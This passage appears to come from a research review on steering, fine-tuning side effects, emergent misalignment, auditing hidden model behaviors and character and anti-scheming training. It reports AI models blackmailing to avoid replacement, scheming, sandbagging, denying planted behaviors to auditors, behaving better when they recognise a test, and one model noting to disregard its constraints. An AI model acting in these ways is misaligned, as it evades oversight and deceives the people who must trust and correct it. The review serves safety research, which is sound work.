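The prompt also needs no training examples. With the full 144 example answers per concept, A-PSR raised the larger model's harmonic-mean score, which combines target effect, relevance and fluency, by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for the tailored prompt. In a test with only 24 examples, A-PSR raised the score by 0.91 and the prompt raised it by 1.06. The LoRA adapter's gain was 0.69 with the full set and 0.09 with 24. The two tests sampled answers differently, so the exact drops are uncertain.

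### How the weights can change a ranking

Several steering methods had the side effect of raising the smaller model's MMLU accuracy when Yang and colleagues applied them weakly. Reversing the steering vectors removed the gains or turned them into losses, so the gains were not just the effect of disturbing the model slightly. The researchers suggest that the steered concepts and the tested ability partly overlap inside the model.

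Such gains can hide serious losses when results are combined into one figure. Suppose one method makes a model more compliant with every kind of request, while another does a little damage on every measure. This example uses invented numbers and only three measures, and positive values mean a worse result.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Exam errors | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.20 | 0.03 |
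| Refusal of harmless requests | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Average with harmful compliance counted twice | 0.065 | 0.038 |

With equal weights, method A looks better because its drop in needless refusals cancels most of the rise in harmful compliance. A developer who cares more about harmful compliance would choose method B.

Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights to test whether their main result depended on weighting the measures equally. For each set, they checked whether any other method, at any strength, beat the tailored prompt on both target effect and combined side effect. When every set of weights was equally likely, no method beat the prompt in 99.8 percent of draws for the smaller model and 99.9 percent for the larger. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, the figures were 88.6 and 92.1 percent. The result therefore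 holds for most weightings, although a developer who cares about only one or two measures might find a method that beats the prompt.

However, a method that no other method beats on both counts isn't necessarily the best one. Most developers would prefer a steering method that scored 1.07 for the concept with no side effects over a prompt that scored 1.08, even though the steering method wouldn't beat the prompt on both counts.

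### Comparing methods at the same target effect

The suite only partly allows methods to be compared at equal target effect. Yang and colleagues ran most steering methods at 14 strengths but each prompting and fine-tuning method at only one setting, so the results don't show whether a milder prompt or a shorter training run would have done better. They also used only one tailored prompt per concept, so the effect of its wording is unknown.

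The choice of layer may have put some steering methods at a disadvantage. Methods that steer at a single layer used layer 20 in both models, which is 77 percent of the way through the smaller model and 48 percent through the larger. Difference-of-means steering might have done better at a different layer. Both models are also small and from the same family, so the ranking could change in larger models that follow instructions more reliably.

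*Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which introduced A-PSR, holds a side effect, coherence, constant instead of the target effect. It compares how strongly models show a persona's traits when their text is as coherent as under prompting. A-PSR outperformed prompting in all three models, and a constant vector at every layer did so in two. This is consistent with the October result, because a method can match prompting on coherence and still do more damage to math or refusals.

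*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) used all three approaches to give models emotions such as anger and joy. Three of the settings for Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same target effect, so they can be compared directly. GPT-4o judged which emotion the model expressed in its open-ended answers. The last column shows how often the model chose the intended emotion in a multiple-choice question about its current state.

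| Method | Intended emotion in open answers | Fluency (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Intended emotion in self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 74.6% | 4.9 | 4.6 | 100% |
| Difference-of-means vector at two layers | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 | 98.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 | 46.7% |

The original model scored 5.0 for fluency and 4.7 for coherence. At this level of emotion, prompting did the least damage to the text and steering did the most. Prompting with examples reached 87.3 percent, and the text was still as coherent as the fine-tuned model's. But whether two methods have the same target effect depends on how researchers measure it. When measured by the self-report question, fine-tuning produced the emotion less than half as reliably as the other two methods.

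The side effects also depended on the emotion. Joy made models easier to mislead about facts, less careful about privacy and more biased in their preferences. Anger made them more toxic but less likely to leak private information.

### A different target, and a different winner

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, steered the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at the same layer, but toward safe answers instead of arbitrary concepts. Difference-of-means steering raised the average safety score from 83.9 to 95.1 percent, while a handwritten safety prompt raised it to 88.6. The average score for fluency, MMLU and math fell about equally, from 51.0 to 50.5 with steering and to 50.4 with the prompt.

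Here, one of the weaker methods from the October suite did at least as well as a prompt on both measures. But the comparison leaves out refusals of harmless requests, a common side effect of steering toward safety.

Fine-tuning did better than steering on the instruction-tuned version of the Gemma model. But on the base version of the same model, the difference-of-means vector reached 79.9 percent, compared with 69.8 percent for fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers.

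The researchers also compared how much steering and prompting change the probabilities of the next token. Putting up to 16 examples of safe or unsafe answers in the context changed the probabilities of the most likely tokens only slightly, while steering changed them substantially. At a steering strength of −8, which pushes toward unsafe answers, the model was close to picking words at random, and none of the five most likely tokens had a probability above 8 percent.

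Steering also changed the behavior more than prompting did. On a test with jailbreak prompts, the original model answered safely 70.4 percent of the time. Examples in the prompt moved that rate to between 58.8 and 83.4 percent, and steering moved it to between 16.6 and 100 percent. At steering strengths below −8, the rate returned to 100 percent because the model was producing repetitive text with nothing harmful in it, so not all of steering's range is useful control.

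The larger shift in probabilities therefore doesn't prove that steering disturbs a model more for the same gain. It would be better to set steering to a strength that also gives 83.4 percent safe answers, then measure each method's KL divergence from the original model on unrelated prompts.

### Broad misalignment from a single example

Steering can also cause the kind of broad misalignment best known from fine-tuning, and it can do so with very little data. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *One-Shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-Relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, obtained vectors by optimization instead of averaging. In its basic form, this method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the vector v to minimize the loss on one example:

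loss(v) = −log P(example answer | request, with v added to the activations)

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that steering vectors for writing vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. Betley and colleagues had got a similar effect by fine-tuning on 6,000 examples.

One example may be enough because a fixed vector adds the same amount whatever the topic, like the general solution in the section on medical advice. The vector can have a narrow effect only if later layers process it differently on different topics.

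*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* compares steering and fine-tuning on the same insecure code. The steering vector is the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same coding requests. The table shows how often four of the six models gave coherent, harmful answers to StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vector |
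|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The steered models gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned ones in all six cases, and a vector from secure code had no comparable effect. But the comparison used a fixed steering strength of 3 instead of matching how often each model wrote insecure code. In separate tests on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful answers was 37.4 percent at a strength of 2.5 and 12.8 percent at 3, so the choice of strength can determine which method looks worse. The test also measures compliance with harmful requests, which Betley and colleagues' models usually still refused, so the vector may mainly weaken refusals without making the model hostile in ordinary conversation.

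Korznikov and colleagues (2025), whose work the same paper discusses, found that random vectors and sparse autoencoder features also weakened refusals, but that their effects carried over only to a limited extent between domains.

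## Old bird names: finding changes nobody tested for

Yang and colleagues scored eleven side effects they had chosen in advance. A test like that can't find a change nobody thought to measure. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds. The models then answered unrelated questions as if it were an earlier century.

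A fixed safety test would probably miss such a change. A judge looking for hostility wouldn't mark down an answer that treats the telegraph as a new invention, and the model may still refuse harmful requests. A knowledge test might record a few more mistakes without showing that they all reflect the same historical period. Reading the training data wouldn't help much either, because a list of old bird names looks harmless. A researcher can check whether the change comes from the age of the names, rather than the subject of birds, by training another copy of the model on the same birds' current names.

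In a similar case, described in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a method that writes new facts directly into the weights. One of the facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model often brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when asked about other things, and it described entertainers as political figures. A standard test of values and personality, which compares the probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No", showed almost no change.

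### Proposing a difference and testing it

Pope and colleagues found the drift by having language models look for it. Their method needs only the answers of the original and changed models, and works in four steps:

1. Sort a large bank of prompts into groups on related subjects, and have both models answer every prompt.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
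3. Give a judge model this description and single answers to other prompts from the group. Without knowing which model wrote an answer, the judge scores from 0 to 100 how well it fits each model's described behavior.
4. Accept the description if the scores separate the two models better than chance would.

The third step uses new prompts because any 20 pairs contain some patterns by chance. A description of a chance pattern will fit the answers it was based on but won't help the judge with answers to new prompts.

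To check the method, the researchers prompted a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the persona prompt. They did this four times for each persona, ignoring the group of prompts about that persona. In every run, at least one accepted description named the persona. On average, 65 percent of the groups produced such a description. Most of the other groups also produced a description that distinguished the two models but named a vaguer, related trait.

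They then applied the method to three real changes: training a model on another model's written reasoning, editing the ten facts, and trying to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs. BOLD is a set of text openings designed to bring out stereotypes.

| Change | Values and personality (135 groups) | BOLD (50 groups) | TruthfulQA (15 groups) |
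|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The zero is reassuring, since a method that always reports something would be useless. But the same model left blanks and stated more false facts when it completed BOLD's texts, so the choice of prompts determined whether the side effect was visible. A prompt can reveal a change like the one from bird names only if the model's response could differ depending on the century it is written for.

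An accepted description may be partly wrong. Many descriptions combine several differences, and the test shows only that the combination helps to tell the models apart. For example, the descriptions of the edited model also mention a greater willingness to justify harm. That is a good reason to test for this willingness directly, since the descriptions don't measure it.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often a described difference appears and how often it identifies the right model when it does. It draws its prompts from real chatbot conversations, using 1,000 to find differences and another 500 to check them. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the description "gives harmful advice" identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4 percent).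 The method also detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

It failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The descriptions mentioned two unplanned effects of the training, shorter answers and more invented facts, but not the assumption. A second method, which compared sparse autoencoder features of the answers, missed it too. Kempf and colleagues went back to the answers and found that the model had never stated the assumption, so reading more of the same answers would not have helped.

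### A thousand comparisons

A wide search has a statistical cost. Suppose a developer compares two models on 1,000 traits and counts a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. If nothing has changed, about 50 traits will still pass:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50

False findings remain a problem even when some changes are real. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 traits have changed and the test detects 80 of them. It will also flag about 45 of the 900 unchanged traits by chance. The developer then has about 125 findings, of which about 36 percent are false, and can't tell from the list which ones they are.

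The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 1,000 traits, each would have to pass at 0.005 percent, which makes even one false finding unlikely but also hides many real changes. Pope and colleagues use the milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the p-values (the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing has changed) from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own limit:

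limit = 0.05 × rank / number of comparisons

The developer finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and accepts it and every smaller one. Here is an example with five invented p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | no |

The developer would accept four findings without a correction and only one with Bonferroni. Under suitable assumptions about how the tests are related, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the average share of false findings at or below 5 percent. Five percent of the 41 accepted descriptions of the edited model is about two. In the Harry Potter case, about seven of the 135 descriptions would have passed an uncorrected 5 percent threshold even if none were true.

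The correction works only if the developer counts every comparison. A developer who reads a thousand pairs of answers, notices one odd habit and tests only that habit on the same answers has in effect made many comparisons but counted only one. Testing the habit on fresh prompts avoids this problem. A correction also can't show what caused a difference, so the developer still needs a control model.

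### Comparing activations before and after training

Someone with the weights of both the original and fine-tuned models can look for changes that don't show in the models' answers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* ran both kinds of model on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions. These averages carried information about the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it.

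They made these differences readable in two ways. The first converts the difference into a list of the words it most favors. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the list included "Culinary". The second adds the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as a steering vector, which makes the model write text resembling its training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a steered model trained on financial advice gave investment tips.

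The researchers gave these clues to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. GPT-5 could also send both models up to five prompts. For comparison, it tried the task without the clues but with up to 50 prompts.

| | Named the broad aim | Gave most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Clues and five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Clues only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no clues | 39% | 1% |

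This is a large advantage over reading the answers alone, but the advantage is in identifying the training aim, which the company that trained the model already knows. Side effects are harder to identify. Six of the models were trained on harmful advice that causes emergent misalignment, and from the clues alone, GPT-5 reliably noticed bad training data or odd behavior in only three of them. The method would be most useful to someone who receives a model from a third party and doesn't know how it was trained.

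*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) presents a method for finding side effects directly. The method compares sparse features of the two models' activations on general text, and it also works without the training data. The paper reports high accuracy at predicting the effects of unlearning and of both harmful and harmless fine-tuning. The method may miss changes in narrow subjects that the general text hardly covers. It finds correlations, so a developer still needs an experiment to confirm the cause.

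### Auditing conversations

Another approach uses a language model as an investigator. It questions the changed model, follows up on odd answers and reports what it thinks is wrong. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models for such investigators in *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and was further trained to deny it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could set system prompts and hold long conversations. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right.

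| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and 50 ready-made audit transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and mass text completion | 58.0% |

In the best tool, another model writes many openings of plain text, without chat formatting, and the test model continues them. This may bring out what the model has learned to hide when it speaks as an assistant. The tool worked best on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on the chat-only rate by more than 2.1 points.

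Extra evidence sometimes made the investigator worse. With transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor whose standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, the number of runs in which it found models that defer to mistaken users rose from 17 to 41 out of 64. But the number in which it found models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. It relied on the transcripts and asked fewer questions of its own. Steering models toward honesty made them claim to have faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up these false leads.

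The success rates give little information about false alarms. The investigator started from the fact that every model had a planted behavior, and it wasn't penalized for nine wrong guesses out of ten. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to check all ten guesses.

### Watching deployed use

After release, a model answers far more prompts than any test contains, so rare behavior that testing missed can still appear. If a habit appears in one answer out of 10,000, a test with 500 prompts has about a 5 percent chance of showing it at least once. A million answers to users would include about 100 examples.

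Someone still has to notice these changes. OpenAI discovered the goblins because users complained and a researcher could count uses of a specific word. Persona vectors can flag changes automatically, but only in traits that someone has already named. Real use also doesn't provide a clean comparison between versions of a model, because a new version may attract different users with different questions. And monitoring detects a problem only after users have encountered it, as happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

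Nobody knows how much monitoring misses, because a list of discovered cases doesn't include the undiscovered ones. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misaligned behavior and published six reports with it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). In one of them, an unreleased model had written instructions into its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. But OpenAI found all six cases during training or evaluation, so they don't show what monitoring can find after release.

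### Asking the model about itself

The easiest test is to ask the changed model to describe itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, checked whether the answer can be trusted. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets that cause emergent misalignment, then showed each model descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a harmful one and asked which it resembled more. They repeated this test on Llama 3.1 70B. Each row of the table names its datasets and lists their results in the same order.

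| Training data | Qwen: harmful answers, worst of ten | Qwen: chose the harmful description | Llama: chose the harmful description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95%, 81%, 76% |
| Insecure code, security and legal advice | 65%, 97%, 92% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1%, 10%, 14% |

The models in the top row, which Weckauff and colleagues call coherent-persona models, behave harmfully and describe themselves as harmful. The inverted-persona models in the bottom row also behave harmfully but describe themselves as aligned. A company that relied on this question would have approved all three Qwen models in the bottom row.

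The harmful rates count a question if any of ten answers to it was harmful, so they overstate how often the models give harmful answers. A model with an independent 10 percent chance of harm in each answer would reach 65 percent on this measure. This overstatement doesn't explain the split, because the security model had the highest harmful rate and still never chose the harmful description.

A second test shows the same split in which kind of assistant the models describe themselves as, but it tells us little about whether they recognize their own answers. The researchers showed each model one of its own answers next to an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99 percent of the time when that answer was harmful. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 14 percent of the time when it was harmful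 and 97 percent of the time when it was harmless. Each pair contained one harmful and one harmless answer, so a model that simply picked the better-behaved one would get about the same scores as the insecure-code model without recognizing anything.

Even when a model describes itself accurately, it may not be inspecting its own workings. If fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character, the model may call itself harmful because that character would. Weckauff and colleagues also asked the models to rate themselves on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned). The inverted models rated themselves 0.28 to 0.41, while the original model rated itself 0.04. Comparing their ratings with the original's would therefore have given some warning, which asking them to choose between two descriptions did not.

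The "bad boy" remarks in o3-mini's reasoning were a kind of self-report that nobody had asked for. Wang and colleagues found that the model mentioned other personas in this way on substantially more prompts after being rewarded for wrong advice than after being rewarded for correct advice.

Researchers have also tried to train models to report on themselves. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behavior. They then trained one LoRA adapter that makes every copy describe its own behavior when asked. Investigators can attach the adapter to a new copy of the same original model when nobody knows how that copy behaves. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeded 59 percent of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent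 for theirs, so the lead may be very small.

False reports are the main weakness. The adapter was applied to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. They claimed to underperform in 33.0 percent of their answers. But so did models with other hidden behaviors, in 15.8 percent of theirs. If one model in 20 really underperformed on purpose, only about 10 percent of such claims would be true:

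(0.05 × 33.0) / (0.05 × 33.0 + 0.95 × 15.8) = 0.10

A developer should therefore compare rates over many answers and not act on a single confession.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested introspection adapters on seven hidden behaviors in Qwen3-14B. The rate of correct reports ranged from 100 percent to zero. Where it was near zero, the models described a wrong behavior more than 95 percent of the time. Their own method trains a new adapter for each model on that model's training data. While the model talks about itself, the adapter keeps its activations close to those that the training prompts produce. This method detected all seven behaviors and roughly halved the false reports. Some of the remaining false reports may come from the questions, which supply part of the model's answer, such as "Yes. One thing a user might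 find unusual".

### From planted changes to ordinary training

Most of these success rates come from models that researchers altered on purpose, because the right answer is known only for those models. Ordinary training probably makes changes harder to find, because it mixes many kinds of data and nobody plants a single behavior to look for.

Activation comparison transfers least well to other cases. The traces it detects seem to arise because every training example shares a subject, so the model can lower its loss by keeping that subject active all the time. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that mixing in one ordinary web text for every ten training documents made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the broad aim of the training. Ordinary chat training left few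 traces or none.

This may also explain why tools that read activations helped so little in AuditBench. Some models learned the planted behavior from example conversations mixed with an equal number of general chats, and on these the tools hardly changed the investigator's success rate. Other models learned from documents that were all about the planted behavior. On those that also had the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. The tools also had no original model to compare with, so the mixture of data can't be the only explanation.

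Introspection adapters are also less accurate when a behavior isn't a recent addition. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviors, both as later additions and as part of the original model. Models reported the behaviors in 22 and 26 percent of answers when they were added after the adapter's training, and in 8 and 10 percent when they had been there from the start.

Comparing answers has worked best on ordinary changes. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and found undocumented differences, which they confirmed by counting. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2 to 11.1 percent. Both changes are easy to see and appear on everyday prompts. There is no list of everything that changed in Gemini, so the number of subtler differences the comparison missed is unknown.

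## Realignment and character training: spread that is wanted

Good behavior can spread from a narrow dataset too. After Wang and colleagues had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code, they trained one copy further on secure code and another on accurate health advice, using four examples per step. Over 35 steps, the misalignment rate fell from well above 10 percent to 0.1 percent with secure code (a single ambiguous answer) and 0.5 percent with health advice. OpenAI's summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that the repair with secure code took 30 steps, or 120 examples, which is 2 percent of the number that had caused the misalignment.

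The health advice is the better evidence of spread, because it had nothing to do with code. However, at the end of the repair, the copy trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the copy trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehavior became less common, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

The toy model from the section on medical advice can reproduce this pattern if its second signal is 1 for coding requests and 0 for everything else. The numbers are again invented. Bad answers start at log-odds of −3, and training on insecure code gives the shared signal and the code signal a weight of 3 each.

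| Stage | Shared weight | Code weight | Insecure code | Bad answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on insecure code | 3 | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Then good health advice | 0 | 3 | 50% | 5% |
| Then secure code instead | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

Health questions don't activate the code signal, so good health advice can lower only the shared weight. Secure code lowers both.

In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues tried to repair a model with data even less related to the data that had damaged it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on dangerous medical advice, after which it gave hostile answers and made absurd claims, such as that Mickey Mouse wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. They then turned six optimistic essays about AI into 1,600 questions and answers and trained the model on them four times. Misaligned answers and factual errors both fell to about their original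 levels.

A reader of the post pointed out that the experiment lacks a control trained on text unrelated to AI. Without one, it is unclear whether the optimism had any effect or whether any further training would have made the model forget the bad advice. A side finding by Wang and colleagues suggests that harmless data doesn't always help. An internal version of GPT-4o, trained only to be helpful, sometimes recommended suicide unprompted, and fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data made this worse. But that was a different model with a different fault, so the control is still needed.

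### Why developers want good traits to spread

A developer can't write a training example for every situation a model will meet, and a model can behave badly in the situations left out. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the alignment training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was ordinary chat, without software tools. In a fictional test, a model working as a company's email agent learned that it was about to be replaced and that an employee involved in replacing it was having an affair. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs.

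Training on this scenario could stop the blackmail but leave the model just as unprepared for other unfamiliar situations. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a long description of the values and behavior it wants from Claude. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes this as a bet that training models to reason about values, and not just to follow guardrails, is safer and more durable than racing to release them faster. The constitution includes reasons for the behavior it describes, which Anthropic thinks makes it more likely to cultivate good values during training.

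### Training a character

Character training tries to change what kind of assistant the model is by default, so that its traits appear on every subject. Companies have published few details of their methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version and used it to give three small models 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving, mathematical and malicious ones. It has three stages:

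1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. One in the humorous constitution describes being comfortable joking about its own imperfections.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts with the constitution in view, and the small model answers the same prompts without it. Training then makes the small model favor the larger model's answers over its own.
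3. The small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, then trains on them.

To see which traits had changed, the researchers offered each model two one-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one in its answer without saying which. GLM 4.5 Air then judged which trait the model had chosen. From 25,000 such answers, the researchers ranked about 150 traits. Training raised the traits described in the constitution and lowered opposing traits that it didn't mention. The loving constitution, for example, made models less arrogant. It also made the three models more alike, raising the average correlation between their rankings from 0.44 to 0.87.

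To test how firmly the character held, the researchers added instructions to 500 prompts telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then guessed the character from the answer. Characters set by a system prompt often disappeared. Steering preserved the character well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training was the most reliable method on average.

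In another test, the original model answered first, in its usual manner, and the trained model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's scores, from 0 to 1, were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 for models after only the first two stages, and 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 after all three. Training on self-written reflections seems to make the character more persistent, though nobody has shown why.

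Character training may reduce some abilities more than Maiya and colleagues suggest. They report notable losses only for the malicious character, whose constitution prescribes misleading answers. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA also fell from 54.7 to 47.4 percent with the loving character and to 47.9 percent with one devoted to human flourishing. This fall in truthfulness resembles the harm from warmth training. The overall effect on ability was mixed, however, because Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, rose by more than 10 points with both characters.

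GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the model answers and judged the trait test, so it may have detected its own style. Most of these tests use everyday prompts. They show that a manner persists when someone tries to change it, but not that a model with a kind manner will act well when it has tools and a reason to misbehave.

### Reasons, documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues measured that kind of conduct with three scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted. They then regenerated the answers with a system prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the prompt before training.

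They also built a "difficult advice" dataset in which the user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. For instance, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The assistant explains what to do and why, in line with the constitution, and never has to resist a temptation itself.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
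| Resisting similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset matched the largest set of scenarios with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer before training, using the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step the misalignment rate was 19 percent.

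Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from reasons than from actions. But the model had written the plain answers itself, without special instructions, so it already predicted them well and had little to learn from them. This could account for part of the gap between 15 and 3 percent. Training on answers that are just as unfamiliar as those with reasons, but that only show the model resisting temptation, would separate the two explanations.

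Anthropic also trained models on documents discussing the constitution and on fictional stories about an AI that behaves well, sets healthy boundaries and stays calm under criticism. This material contained no conversations to imitate, and the stories did not target blackmail, but a large mixture of the documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes matter or whether any stories about a kind AI would work.

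In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly how documents can steer what a model learns from later examples. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese. One copy's documents attributed it to a preference for affordable things, and the other's to a fondness for American culture. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed that taste, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterward, the first copy favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

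With documents about why a model should accept being replaced, the same procedure reduced the rate of harmful actions in email-agent tests from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations without tools. Neither the documents nor the examples alone produced nearly as large a reduction.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a rulebook: five rules alone, the same rules with reasons, and the same rules with many detailed subrules. Adding either reasons or subrules reduced harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B twisted a safety rule to justify doing harm in 20 percent of cases with the rules alone, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with reasons.

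Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, so their scores are not evidence of spread. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. This comparison is better evidence for broad training than the perfect scores are, though the two models also differ in other ways.

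### Anti-scheming training and models that recognize tests

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to teach the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini not to scheme, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). They trained the models to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to share its reasoning with people and to make no exception for unfamiliar situations.

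The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. To test how far the effect of training spread, they used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other people had built independently of the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained. The models quoted the principles in their reasoning and applied them to new tasks.

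Training also made the models more likely to notice that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added such remarks. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they recognized a test.

In a separate OpenAI test using conversations representative of real use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. In these conversations, a model might, for example, claim to have fixed code that it hadn't. The two tests measure different things, so this doesn't prove that test awareness caused the difference in results. But it does mean that 0.4 percent is a poor estimate of how often the trained o3 would deceive someone in ordinary use. Ordinary reinforcement learning for ability also increased test awareness,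 so the problem would remain if OpenAI abandoned anti-scheming training.

### Can anyone rely on it?

The case for broad training is that only it prepares a model for situations its rules don't list. A model that has learned only a list of forbidden acts has no guidance in those situations, whereas one that understands the purpose of a rule may work out what to do. The results with difficult advice and with explained rules support this.

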